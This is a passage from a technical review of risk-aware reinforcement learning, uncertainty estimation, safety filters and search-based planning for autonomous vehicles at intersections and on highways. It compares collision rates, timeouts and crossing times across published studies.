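In sparse traffic, the DQN and the risk-neutral quantile network both collided in about 11 percent of episodes. They drove through the intersection at full speed when no crossing car was in sight. A network trained with CVaR at α = 0.5 instead slowed down until it could see past the obstruction, early enough to stop if a car appeared. This reduced collisions from 10.8 to 0.1 percent and raised the crossing time from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds. The added crossing time was about 77 seconds per avoided collision, compared with about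 six minutes at the same α in dense traffic.

Both quantile networks had learned that a collision was possible. In one situation with a hidden car, both predicted a less than 10 percent chance of a negative return. The policies differ because they weigh that chance differently, and the risk-neutral one ignores it because of the reward function.

A collision changes the reward from +10 to −10, and each second of delay takes 5 percent off the reward for crossing. Let $p$ be the probability of a collision if the truck does not wait, and $n$ the number of seconds it would have to wait to cross safely. If a collision and a crossing happen at about the same time, driving on has the higher average return when

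$$1 - 2p > 0.95^n, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < \frac{1 - 0.95^n}{2}$$

For a delay of 8.2 seconds, the limit is about 17 percent, so the policy that crashes in one in nine episodes scores better under the reward function it learned from. If the collision penalty were 100 instead of 10, the limit would be about 3 percent, and speeding through would no longer earn more reward. A hundredfold reduction in collisions thus partly corrects for a reward function that penalized collisions too lightly.

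Hoel and colleagues do not report results for the variance rule in sparse traffic, so the comparison there is between two kinds of training. The rule would face a harder task than in dense traffic, because the truck approaches at full speed and the rule can help only if the variance exceeds the threshold before the last 38 m.

### Cars faster than any in training

The variance rule covers only aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, Hoel and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks. Each network stores each transition in its memory with a probability of one half, so the ten learn from different data. In each training episode, one randomly chosen network drives.

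Training the networks on different data might not be enough to make them disagree about situations that none of them has seen. Each network's output therefore includes the output of a second network, whose random weights never change. During training, the adjustable network learns to compensate for the random one in familiar situations. It hasn't learned to do this in unfamiliar ones, so the ten estimates diverge. If the variance of their average returns exceeds a second threshold, the truck follows the backup policy.

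Hoel and colleagues tested the policy with crossing cars whose top speed rose in steps from 15 m/s, the highest in training, to 25 m/s. The truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, so no cars were hidden from it. Without the second threshold, collisions increased markedly as the cars got faster. With a strict threshold, collisions fell almost to zero, but more episodes ended in timeouts. In one example without the threshold, the truck pulled out as if an approaching car were going slower than its actual 23 m/s, and the car hit it. With the threshold, the truck stopped in time.

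The ensemble can detect an unfamiliar situation but can't determine how to drive in it. As long as fast cars keep coming, the networks' outputs keep differing and the truck stays stopped. This is safe at an intersection but hardly useful, and it requires a place to stop. Detection also failed when there were too few networks or the random part was too small, because the outputs were then too similar to reveal the danger. Hoel and colleagues suggest using the detected situations for further training.

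The ensemble also helped in ordinary traffic. *Ensemble quantile networks* (EQN), the method that combines the ensemble with learned return distributions, had a collision rate of 0.9 percent and a crossing time of 32.0 seconds in the dense scenario with no thresholds. That is about half the collision rate of a single quantile network, with a slightly shorter crossing time. A variance threshold of 1.5 reduced the collision rate to 0.3 percent and increased the crossing time to 47.2 seconds. The remaining collisions could be removed either by lowering the variance threshold to 1.0, which increased the crossing time to 71.1 seconds, or by adding an epistemic threshold, which increased it to only 48.9 seconds.

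This result is the study's clearest evidence that the last remaining collisions can be prevented with a smaller increase in crossing time. Hoel and colleagues attribute the effect to situations that were rare in training. A strict variance threshold also prevents those collisions, but it stops the truck in many other situations. The ensemble requires more training time instead, taking 96 hours, four times as long as a single quantile network.

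### A check for the worst case

Neither threshold guarantees safety, because both depend on what the networks have learned. Hoel and colleagues expect a real vehicle to need a separate safety layer. Kamran and colleagues built a system with such a layer for crossing and merging at intersections with blocked views. Their quantile network, which can drive at any α the designer chooses, proposes an action every 0.3 seconds, and a fixed check then decides whether the car may take it.

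The check computes where the car would be at the next decision if everything went as badly as its assumptions allow:

- A hidden car is at the nearest point that the sensors cannot see and is driving at maximum speed.
- A visible car on a crossing lane is closer and faster than it appears, by three standard deviations of the measurement error, and is accelerating.
- The car in front brakes to a standstill.

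From that position, the car must still be able either to stop at least half a meter before the point of conflict or to clear the intersection with half a second to spare. If it can do neither, an emergency maneuver replaces the action. The check covers only one step ahead and only the nearest vehicle in each lane, so it needs little computation.

The reward function adds 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for an action that fails the check, so the network never learns about collisions directly. A low α makes it avoid actions that might trigger an emergency maneuver.

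None of the policies collided in the 30 test scenarios, not even a simple rule that always takes the fastest action the check permits. The check thus explains why there were no collisions, and the network affects only how quickly and smoothly the car drives. Kamran and colleagues report crossing times and a measure of interference, which is the sum of the squared emergency jerks divided by the number of episodes. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so the measure reflects both how abrupt the interventions were and how often they occurred.

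| Policy | Time, accurate sensors | Interference | Time, noisy sensors | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest permitted action | 7.69 s | 83.6 | 7.75 s | 92.3 |
| Quantile network, α chosen for speed | 9.80 s | 25.0 | 8.80 s | 43.1 |
| Quantile network, α chosen for comfort | 11.73 s | 10.0 | 11.08 s | 25.5 |
| DQN | 20.00 s | 10.8 | 21.40 s | 14.2 |

In both conditions, 30 percent of the other drivers yield to the car. Moving from the fastest α to the most comfortable one adds about two seconds to the crossing and reduces interference by 60 percent with accurate sensors and by 41 percent with noisy ones. The DQN takes about twice as long, and with accurate sensors it is no more comfortable. The comparison favors the quantile network somewhat, because Kamran and colleagues tried ten values of α on the test scenarios and reported the best for each purpose.

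With such a check in place, a more cautious network makes the ride more comfortable, not safer. The check itself must add some crossing time, since it forbids gaps that would usually be safe, but the paper does not report any runs without it. The added time also depends on how abruptly the car may react. Allowing a higher emergency jerk made the rule-based policy faster and less comfortable.

The guarantee holds only if the assumptions do. In the simulator, measurement errors never exceed three standard deviations, so the assumed error bound always holds. On a road, a sensor may miss a vehicle, or a driver may exceed the assumed maximum speed. The fast cars in the test of Hoel and colleagues would break the speed assumption. An ensemble might flag them as unfamiliar, while the check would continue to approve actions based on the wrong maximum speed.

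### Correcting the action instead of stopping

Stopping is a crude response to risk. Three studies by overlapping groups of researchers at Tongji University in Shanghai test smaller corrections. All three simulate an intersection of four-lane roads without traffic lights, where a car controls both its acceleration and steering. The other drivers look two seconds ahead and yield according to the right of way. The studies report average speed and the share of episodes that time out, which they call "frozen", rather than crossing time.

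In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) train two additional networks to estimate the future risk of an action. The risk is high if the predicted paths of two vehicles overlap, with each vehicle's outline enlarged by 20 to 50 percent to allow for prediction errors. During driving, the program uses the higher of the two estimates. If it exceeds a limit, the program changes the acceleration and steering in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the estimate. It stops when the estimate is below the limit or after 50 steps, so the vehicle can still take an action whose estimated risk is above the limit.

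Averaged over left turns, right turns and driving straight on, this lowered the collision rate from 4.3 to 1.6 percent. Timeouts, which occur after 25 seconds, rose from 0.0 to 0.5 percent, and the average speed fell by less than 2 percent, from 8.52 to 8.37 m/s. All the timeouts came from left turns, where the car has to find a gap in oncoming traffic. But the cost estimates also influence the training of the driving policy, so comparing the two trained systems doesn't isolate the effect of the correction at decision time.

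A change to the network had a larger effect than the risk assessment. Leng and colleagues added an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the vehicles that matter most for the decision. Without risk assessment, it reduced the collision rate from 15.2 to 4.3 percent. Changing the reward function can also have a large effect. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) compares several versions of a risk-aware reward at intersections that were not used in training. Depending on the version, the car collided in 20 to 43 percent of episodes in the lightest traffic and in 39 to 63 percent in the densest. Timeouts never exceeded 1 percent, so these policies had plenty of time to drive more slowly.

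*Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a *control barrier function* to filter the network's actions. The function is the squared distance to another vehicle minus the squared minimum distance, so it is positive while the car is far enough away. The filter lets this value shrink by only a limited fraction per step and makes the smallest change to the network's action that respects this limit.

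Such a filter can be too strict. Suppose the minimum distance is 5 m and the function may shrink by at most 10 percent every tenth of a second, the fraction used in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, the most recent of the three Tongji studies. At a distance of 10 m, the function is 100 − 25 = 75 and may fall to 67.5. The distance may then shrink by only 38 cm in that tenth of a second, a closing speed of 3.8 m/s. The other cars at this intersection start at 6 to 10 m/s, so the filter forbids many maneuvers that would not cause a collision.

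Yu and colleagues therefore make the filter depend on the uncertainty of an ensemble of quantile networks, with a stricter limit as the uncertainty rises. The filter also uses each network to compare the CVaR of the original action with that of the corrected one. If the current uncertainty is higher than in 80 percent of earlier situations, for example, the car keeps the original action only if more than 80 percent of the networks give it the better CVaR.

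| Filter | Collisions | Timeouts | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 1.2% | 7.82 m/s |
| Fixed | 2.8% | 27.8% | 6.79 m/s |
| Adjusted to uncertainty | 3.7% | 4.7% | 7.77 m/s |

Compared with no filter, the fixed filter adds about 3.5 timeouts for every collision it avoids, and the adjusted filter adds about 0.5. The fixed filter has a slightly lower collision rate, but a car that fails to cross in more than a quarter of its attempts is of little use. These rates may be inexact, because the fixed filter's success, collision and timeout rates add up to almost 104 percent, so the researchers seem to have counted some episodes twice.

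Yu and colleagues added the fixed filter to a network that had already finished training. In the 2026 study, a fixed filter was active during training as well, and the car timed out in 82 to 86 percent of episodes, depending on the type of filter, because it hardly moved during training and had little chance to learn how to cross. When the filter was adjusted to uncertainty, the better of two versions timed out in 3.2 percent of episodes, compared with 0.1 percent without a filter. Its rate of violations, which include collisions and breaches of traffic rules, was 4.5 percent, compared with 10.1 percent without a filter. The filter therefore again added roughly one timeout for every two violations it avoided. It also reduced the average speed from 7.8 to 7.3 m/s.

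In theory, a fixed barrier function keeps a car at a safe distance if the car starts at one and always stays within the limit. The adjusted filter gives up this guarantee in exchange for speed, since it loosens the limit whenever uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, as it is in most situations. But the guarantee was already weak in practice, since the fixed filter of the same type had a violation rate of 4.6 percent even though the car rarely crossed. The filter assumes that other vehicles keep their current speed and direction, and it may require more braking than the car can produce.

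The 2026 study also criticizes rules that switch to a backup policy at a threshold, because the right threshold often depends on the scenario. Its example is a system that hands control to a second trained policy when the estimated risk is too high, which timed out in 42 percent of episodes and still had a 15 percent violation rate. The variance rule of Hoel and colleagues did far better at moderate settings, but they measured it in only one kind of traffic. There, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 added 22 seconds to every crossing, so a value that works at one intersection could easily be too strict at another.

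## Adding a search with a predictive model to a learned policy

The thresholds and filters described so far act mostly on stored estimates and inherit their errors. In a search, the car's program instead tries many sequences of actions in a predictive model of the traffic, scores the predicted outcomes and executes only the first action of the sequence it selects. It repeats the search from the new situation a fraction of a second later.

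Scoring sequences also removes part of the mismatch between risk-neutral estimates and cautious driving. In the two-decision counterexample, the car stopped immediately at $\alpha = 0.5$ because the stored distribution included a later gamble. A two-step search would score "roll forward, then play safe" separately and find its certain return of 1.

### Tree search guided by a network

*Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2019) tests a network and a search separately and together. It adapts AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go by combining a network with *Monte Carlo tree search*. This search builds a tree of possible futures from random samples, taking most of them from the branches that look best so far.

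In their simulation, a 12 m truck drives on a one-way highway with four lanes and about 20 cars. Every 0.75 seconds it keeps, lowers or raises its cruise-control setting, or moves toward the lane on its left or right. The network takes the traffic situation as input. Its outputs are a probability for each of the five actions, which guides the search, and an estimate of the return from that situation. For each decision, the program repeats these steps 2,000 times:

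1. Starting from the current situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(s,a)}{Q_{\max}} + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b) + 1}}{N(s,a) + 1}$$

2. If the action has few sampled outcomes so far, the program draws a new one from the traffic model. Otherwise it picks one of the earlier outcomes at random and returns to step 1 from there.
3. The network estimates the return from the new outcome.
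4. The program passes the result back along the path and updates the averages and counts of every action on it.

Here $Q$ is the average return the search has found for the action, $Q_{\max}$ the highest possible return, $N$ the number of times the search has tried the action, $P$ the probability the network gives it and $c$ a constant. The second term favors actions that have a high probability and that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search tries the action, so the search can move away from a bad action even if the network gave it a high probability. After the last repetition, the truck takes the action the search tried most often.

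The limit in step 2 is necessary because positions and speeds are continuous. Without it, every sample would be a new situation and the tree would never grow beyond its first layer. The limit rises slowly, so an action that the search has tried 1,000 times has about eight different outcomes.

The search also helps train the network. Training adjusts the network's probabilities to match how often the search tried each action, and adjusts its value estimate using the returns the truck received. About 100,000 decisions, or roughly 20 hours of driving, were enough.

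In the harder of two tasks, the truck starts in the leftmost lane and must be in the rightmost lane by an exit 1,000 m ahead. The network alone succeeded in 14 percent of 100 test episodes, a tree search without the network in 70 percent, and the two combined in all 100. A simple rule that moves the truck right whenever it is safe succeeded in 54 percent. In one situation, 300 m before the exit, the truck could reach the exit only by first slowing down and letting six cars pass. Only the combination found this solution. The search without the network did not look far enough ahead, and under the rule the truck accelerated and got stuck.

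In the other task, the truck only has to drive close to its desired speed. The network alone drove faster than a standard rule-based driver. With 30 repetitions per decision, the network and search together did better than a plain search with 2,000.

These results do not show whether search prevents collisions, because Hoel and colleagues removed every action that could lead to one, and the truck never caused a crash with any method. The comparison also favors the combination of search and network. They trained the network to guide a search, and a network trained to drive by itself might have reached the exit more often. The search also used the same traffic formulas as the simulator, so its model was exact except for how aggressive each driver was, which the program estimated from the driver's past movements.

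### Collisions and the length of the search

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues, 2026) reports collision counts from a simulated 500 m highway without lanes, on which every vehicle runs the same program. Each vehicle uses a search to choose among 15 combinations of forward and sideways acceleration, assuming that all nearby vehicles keep their current speed and direction. A neural network guides this search, and was trained to imitate the choices of a long search with 1,000 repetitions per decision.

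The table gives the number of collisions in one hour of traffic. The search results are averages over five runs.

| Method | 5,400 vehicles/h | 9,400 vehicles/h | 12,000 vehicles/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 22 | 35 | 61 |
| Network and search, 30 repetitions | 114 | 121 | 401 |
| Network and search, 50 repetitions | 30 | 44 | 95 |
| Network and search, 100 repetitions | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Network and search, 200 repetitions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
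| Search alone, 200 repetitions | 3 | 5 | 9 |

A long enough search eliminated the collisions without slowing the traffic down. In the densest traffic, the average speed was 27.5 m/s with network and search and 27.0 m/s with the network alone. However, a short search caused more collisions than no search. With 30 repetitions and 15 actions, the program tries each action about twice, so one lucky sample can make an action look best. At 30 and 50 repetitions, the network's guidance made the search slightly worse. Peridis and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned from much longer searches.

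The network alone is again a weak baseline, since it is an imperfect copy of the search and chose the same action in only 72 percent of cases. Traffic in which every vehicle runs the same program is also easier to predict than traffic with human drivers. The vehicles make room for faster ones behind them, and without this behavior the plain search still had about four collisions per hour in light traffic with 1,000 repetitions. It is also unclear whether 200 repetitions would fit into a quarter of a second on a real vehicle, because the program's mix of two programming languages made it too slow to test this.

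### SAFER: planning in a learned world model

Both tree searches predict traffic with hand-written formulas. A *world model* is a neural network that learns to predict traffic from driving data. In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a world model to plan on top of a learned policy. They measure the effects of the search and the risk score separately in the CARLA simulator.

The system receives the car's speed and controls and a map-like view from above, 38 m wide, which the simulator draws without errors. The world model compresses each observation into 256 numbers. It predicts these numbers for the next 1.6 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds, from the last 1.6 seconds of observations and a planned sequence of 16 actions. Other networks use these predictions to estimate the rewards, the return after the end of the sequence and the probability of a collision.

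A world model trained only on good driving would learn little about crashes. Qu and colleagues therefore collected simulator data from 13 partially trained versions of a reinforcement-learning agent, and from a competent expert agent whose controls they sometimes disturbed, for example by making it brake late. The resulting 22 million time steps include about 30,600 collisions. For every situation, including those after a mistake, the researchers recorded both what happened and the action the expert would have chosen.

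The policy in this system is a network that learned to copy those expert choices, so it has seen how to recover from mistakes. Every 0.1 seconds, the planner uses it as a starting point:

1. It assembles 135 candidate sequences of 16 accelerations and steering angles. One is the policy's own plan, six are slight variations of it, and 128 are random variations of the plan from the previous moment.
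2. The world model predicts the outcome of each candidate, and the planner scores it.
3. The planner averages the 16 best candidates, giving more weight to higher scores, and draws 128 new variations around this average.
4. After scoring a second time and averaging again, the car executes the first action of the result.

This method is called *model predictive path integral control*. The score of a candidate is

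$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{15} \gamma^k S_k\, \hat r_k + \gamma^{16} S_{16}\, \hat V - 50\,\bar\rho$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward at step $k$, $S_k$ the predicted probability that the episode is still running, and $\hat V$ the return that the expert would get from the last predicted situation. The risk term $\bar\rho$ is the predicted probability that a collision has already happened, averaged over the 16 steps. A collision that is certain from the ninth step on therefore costs 25 points, and one that is certain only at the last step costs about 3. Good plans score around 50.

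Unlike CVaR, the risk term rises in proportion to the predicted collision probability. It works like a larger collision penalty in the reward function, except that the designer can change it without retraining. The planner also still depends on a stored estimate, $\hat V$, which assumes that the expert takes over. A turn across traffic takes four seconds or more, and everything after the first 1.6 seconds enters the score only through $\hat V$.

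A network trained to predict collisions from recorded driving can wrongly learn that braking leads to crashes, because drivers brake hard when they are in danger. Qu and colleagues counter this during training by comparing each recorded sequence with a copy that brakes harder and penalizing the network if it rates the copy as riskier.

### Search alone did not help

Qu and colleagues tested each version on 76 routes with three random seeds, for 228 episodes in all. The routes are 0.5 to 4.9 km long and run through dense traffic. An episode continues after a collision but ends if the car is blocked for 90 seconds. The first three rows of the table use the same trained networks. The fourth row uses the same policy, but its world model was trained further.

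| Version | Vehicles hit per 100 km | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Red lights run per 100 km | Stop signs run per 100 km | Routes finished without collision | Blocked episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 27.9 | 19.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 38.6% | 14.9% |
| Planner without risk term | 31.7 | 20.6 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 38.2% | 7.0% |
| Planner with risk term | 28.3 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 50.4% | 4.8% |
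| The same, model adapted online | 20.6 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 57.5% | 6.6% |

Without the risk term, the planner got stuck half as often as the policy alone, but it did not avoid more collisions. With the risk term, it hit 35 percent fewer pedestrians than the policy alone and about as many vehicles. Vehicle collision rates varied by 4 to 5 per 100 km between seeds, so the differences among the first three rows are too small to interpret. The pedestrian collision rate fell by 6.8, which is almost twice the variation of 3.7 for the policy alone.

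It is unclear why only pedestrians benefited. In a separate test on recorded crashes, the risk network predicted the timing of collisions better for vehicles than for pedestrians, so one would expect the opposite.

The paper gives confidence intervals only for the *driving score*. This score is the completed share of the route multiplied by a factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The policy alone scored 0.647. Adding the planner changed the score by −0.028 (95 percent interval −0.078 to +0.021), so the search alone had no clear effect. Adding the risk term then raised the score by 0.082 (interval 0.034 to 0.131). The paper gives no interval for the combined effect of the planner and the risk term, which is the comparison that matters most for a two-step design.

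In the intersection studies, lower collision rates usually came with longer waits, but here the planner with the risk term was blocked less often than the policy alone. Per 100 km, it had about seven fewer collisions but ran about seven more red lights and stop signs. It also drove much less smoothly than the policy. Its acceleration command changed six times as much from one step to the next, and its steering command changed more than twenty times as much.

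One decision by the adapted version illustrates how the risk term can help. The car approaches a left bend at 6.3 m/s, and a pedestrian stands at the inner curb about 13 m ahead. The policy's plan cuts the bend and has a risk penalty of 9.0 points. The planner instead chooses a plan that follows the lane and has a penalty of 0.2. The chosen plan scores 19.8 points higher overall. The risk term accounts for 8.8 of those points, and most of the rest comes from the low rewards that the world model predicts near the curb.

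In another test, Qu and colleagues started the planner shortly before 200 recorded collisions, and in 98.5 percent of them it braked harder than the recorded driver had. The average predicted risk was 0.166 for the recorded actions, 0.016 for the policy's own plan and 0.013 for the planner's. By the model's estimate, the policy alone would also have avoided nearly all of these crashes, so the test is weaker evidence for adding the planner than the braking result suggests.

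### The optimizer's curse

A planner that picks the candidate with the highest predicted score tends to pick one whose score is an overestimate. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose 135 candidates are all equally good and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate would then be about 2.6 too high on average. With four candidates, as at the T-junction, it would be about 1.0 too high.

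The error does no harm in this example because every candidate is equally good. It becomes harmful when the model scores some candidates more accurately than others. Suppose that 100 candidates resemble the training data and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 35 are unfamiliar maneuvers that are actually one point worse, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring familiar candidate then scores about 0.5 above its true value, but the highest-scoring unfamiliar one scores about 1.1 above the true value of a familiar candidate. The planner therefore picks an unfamiliar maneuver about nine times out of ten.

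Qu and colleagues state the problem in two propositions. Let $J(a)$ be the predicted score of candidate $a$, $J^\star(a)$ its true value and $e(a) = J(a) - J^\star(a)$ the error. The planner picks $\hat a$, while $a^\star$ is the candidate that is really best. Since the planner preferred $\hat a$, we know that $J(\hat a) \ge J(a^\star)$. Writing each score as the true value plus the error and rearranging gives

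$$J^\star(a^\star) - J^\star(\hat a) \le e(\hat a) - e(a^\star)$$

The left side is the loss from picking the wrong candidate plan. It can't exceed the difference between the model's errors on just two plans, the chosen one and the best one. If the model overrates the chosen plan by 3 points and underrates the best plan by 1, the car loses at most 4 points.

The other proposition follows by averaging over all the models that training might have produced. If the model is right on average about every fixed candidate, the average of $e(a^\star)$ is zero. The planner therefore overestimates its chosen candidate by at least as much, on average, as it loses by choosing it. So a model can be unbiased about every fixed plan and still overestimate the plans that the car carries out.

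The curse should affect the real planner less than the example suggests. The planner's candidates are variations of a few plans, so their errors are similar and partly cancel when it compares them. It also averages 16 candidates and executes the result, rather than executing the single best one. Still, the curse is a plausible reason why the search without a risk term ran more red lights than the policy it started from, since the search, unlike the policy, does not stay close to what the expert would do.

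### Learning from the planner's own mistakes

One remedy is to let the car carry out the plans the model overrates and learn from the results. Qu and colleagues let the planner drive for another million steps in the simulator, about 28 hours, while continuing to train the world model, the reward estimates and the risk network. They kept the policy and the estimate of the expert's return fixed because the new driving data did not include the expert's judgments.

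With the adapted planner, the car hit 27 percent fewer vehicles and 31 percent fewer pedestrians than with the unadapted one. The driving score rose by 0.066, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.119. Driving also became somewhat smoother, though the acceleration command still changed five times as much per step as with the policy alone. Adapting only the traffic prediction, and not the reward and risk estimates, raised the score by 0.017, which was not significant, and did not reduce the number of pedestrians hit.

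The driving score rose in the four towns where the car had practiced but stayed the same in two towns that were not part of any training. The comparison with the policy alone became less fair, because the planner's model had a million additional steps of experience that the policy did not have.

Qu and colleagues then added 6.5 million steps of data, many of them with pedestrians stepping into the road, and retrained the whole system, including the policy. This final version hit 16.0 vehicles and 5.5 pedestrians per 100 km. It was blocked in 11.0 percent of episodes, up from 6.6 percent. Its driving score rose from 0.768 to 0.801, but the increase was not significant.

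### Low predicted risk before real collisions

The final version collided 68 times while moving in its 228 test episodes. The median predicted probability of a crash within 1.6 seconds stayed below 0.02 until impact. The prediction exceeded 0.5 during the last 1.6 seconds in only 4 percent of the collisions with vehicles and 5 percent of those with pedestrians. A probability of 0.02 lowers a plan's score by at most one point, so in most of these cases the risk term had almost no influence.

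The risk network had looked far better on recorded crashes. From one second before impact, an earlier version gave a probability above 0.5 in at least 95 percent of them, and it raised no false alarms in 4,500 decisions from safe driving. Those recordings came from the training data, which makes the test easier. They also came from other drivers, who chose their actions without using the risk network. The planner uses the network to avoid plans that look dangerous, so the remaining crashes are mostly those the network fails to predict. The optimizer's curse would predict this, although the car also replans every 0.1 seconds and may not carry out the plan whose risk the network estimated.

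The network often assigns a higher risk to the more dangerous situation, even when its probabilities are much too low. In 89 percent of random pairings, the predicted risk two seconds before a collision is higher than the predicted risk at a moment of safe driving. In the safe episodes used for comparison, the predicted risk never reached 0.04. A fallback rule that stopped the car at a predicted risk of 0.5 would miss about 19 out of 20 collisions, so a useful threshold would have to be far lower.

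The risk network also gave the policy's own plan a collision probability above 0.5 at 315 moments. In 98 percent of them, the planner found a plan that the network rated as safe, and in 92 percent no collision followed within three seconds. Nobody replayed these moments with the policy in control, so it is unknown how many crashes the change of plan prevented.

### A policy that needs no search while driving

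A world model can also improve a policy before the car drives. DreamerV3, a method by Hafner and colleagues, trains a policy on situations that a world model generates. The trained policy then chooses actions without search. Alver and Precup call this approach background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning.

Qu and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on the same data as the final version of SAFER, but without the expert's recorded choices or the additional million steps of driving. They also trained TD-MPC2, which searches with a world model while driving, and IQL, which learns from recorded data without a world model.

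| Method | Search while driving | Driving score | Vehicles hit per 100 km | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Blocked episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER, final version | yes | 0.80 | 16.0 | 5.5 | 11.0% |
| DreamerV3 | no | 0.82 | 17.1 | 1.1 | 11.8% |
| IQL | no | 0.73 | 19.3 | 4.2 | 21.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.43 | 27.2 | 5.6 | 52.6% |

DreamerV3 and SAFER did not differ significantly in driving score, but DreamerV3 hit far fewer pedestrians. It also ran no stop signs, while SAFER ran 1.8 per 100 km. Better training can therefore apparently achieve the same improvement that the risk term brings to a copied policy. Nobody added a planner with a risk term to DreamerV3, so the results do not rule out that search could improve a strong policy. However, TD-MPC2 shows that searching with a world model does not guarantee good driving.

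The order changes in MetaDrive, a second simulator, where Qu and colleagues tested the car in 100 scenarios from recorded traffic. The car drove each scenario twice, once in the original traffic, which did not react to it, and once with an added opponent whose path a program chose to try to cause a collision. The table gives the share of episodes in which the car hit another vehicle.

| Method | Original traffic | With opponent |
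|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 18.6% | 31.4% |
| DreamerV3 | 19.4% | 44.3% |
| CAT | 15.5% | 32.1% |
| CurricuVLM | 16.0% | 25.1% |

CAT and CurricuVLM train a policy on generated dangerous scenarios and do not search while driving. Both crashed less often than SAFER in the original traffic, and CurricuVLM also crashed less often against the opponent. SAFER completed more of each route than either and drove faster, which gave it more opportunities to crash. The comparison with CAT is the most interesting because SAFER's policy in MetaDrive copies an agent trained with CAT. These results show no clear safety benefit from the search over that kind of policy, but the CAT figures come from an earlier paper with its own training run, and Qu and colleagues do not report how their copied policy performs without the search in this simulator.

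### Better risk predictions for the same candidates

Other recent systems, such as RaWMPC (Sun et al., 2026), also combine a world model with an explicit estimate of risk. According to Qu and colleagues, RaWMPC adds the predicted probabilities of driving events to the cost of each plan, much as SAFER does. Its world model learns about danger through deliberate exposure to hazardous situations, without expert demonstrations.

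*CorrRisk-WM* (Guo and Langari, 2026) examines how much the quality of the risk prediction matters. Its world model predicts how the surrounding traffic will move over two seconds and estimates, for each of 16 candidate trajectories, the probability that another road user will enter the space around it or come close. A fixed formula then picks a trajectory, mainly by risk and to a small extent by progress. Guo and Langari replaced only the risk predictor and kept the candidates and the formula the same.

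The study used 29,176 recorded scenes from real traffic. A collision means that the chosen trajectory overlaps another road user's recorded path. The car never drives the trajectory, so other road users cannot react to it. The accuracy column gives the average precision for predicting whether another road user will enter the space around a trajectory, where 1 is perfect.

| Risk predictor | Accuracy | Collisions | Progress in two seconds |
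|---|---|---|---|
| CorrRisk-WM | 0.86 | 4.88% | 15.4 m |
| Network without a world model | 0.72 | 5.31% | 14.5 m |
| World model, risk computed from distances | 0.89 | 7.03% | 14.6 m |
| Constant speed with random deviations | 0.13 | 6.46% | 16.7 m |
| Constant speed | 0.48 | 8.07% | 15.9 m |

Better risk prediction can lead to better choices, since CorrRisk-WM had 40 percent fewer collisions than the assumption of constant speed, with almost the same progress. But accuracy over all candidates is a poor guide to the result, as the most accurate predictor led to more collisions than the least accurate one. Part of the reason is that something can enter the space around a trajectory without hitting the car. The second proposition in *SAFER* suggests another reason. The loss depends on the errors at the chosen candidate and the best candidate, which an average over all candidates can hide.

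All five versions choose by risk, so the experiment does not test a policy alone. It supports the narrower conclusion that when a system scores its options by risk, how it predicts that risk can change the collision rate by several percentage points.

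## Checking and ranking a learned planner's trajectories

CorrRisk-WM, which chooses among 16 complete trajectories by predicted risk, is an example of the two-step design most common in current driving research. A network proposes one or more trajectories several seconds long, and a second component ranks, repairs or vetoes them. Unlike the planner in *SAFER*, this component usually doesn't search for better plans of its own. Several times per second, the car's program goes through these steps:

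1. A network, usually one that has learned to imitate human drivers, proposes trajectories.
2. The program predicts where the other road users will be over the next few seconds.
3. It scores each trajectory for collisions and progress, and often for comfort and traffic rules.
4. It executes the trajectory with the best score, or a fallback such as an emergency stop if none is acceptable.

The score can come from hand-written rules, such as "no overlap with another vehicle's predicted position", or from a network trained to estimate risk. Even hand-written rules need a prediction of what other road users will do. They are usually applied to what those road users will probably do, but Kamran and colleagues assume the worst they could do.

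### A fallback layer for a single proposal

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, added a hand-written check to a network that had learned from 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The network proposes one trajectory, and the fallback layer rejects it in any of these cases:

- It exceeds limits on acceleration, jerk or curvature.
- It runs a red light or stop sign, violates the right of way or leaves the drivable surface.
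- It overlaps the predicted position of another road user or comes too close to one in distance or time.

If the trajectory passes, the car executes it unchanged. Otherwise the layer generates alternatives along the lane that keep the current speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It applies the same tests to these and executes the passing one closest to the network's proposal, which is not necessarily the safest.

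Vitelli and colleagues tested the same network with and without the layer in a closed-loop simulation built from 80 hours of recorded driving. The other road users followed their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid a crash.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
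| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer reduced collisions by 95 percent, but it added about three instances of passive driving for every four collisions it prevented. Driving counts as passive when the car is more than 5 m/s slower than the human driver in the recording and has fallen behind that driver's position.

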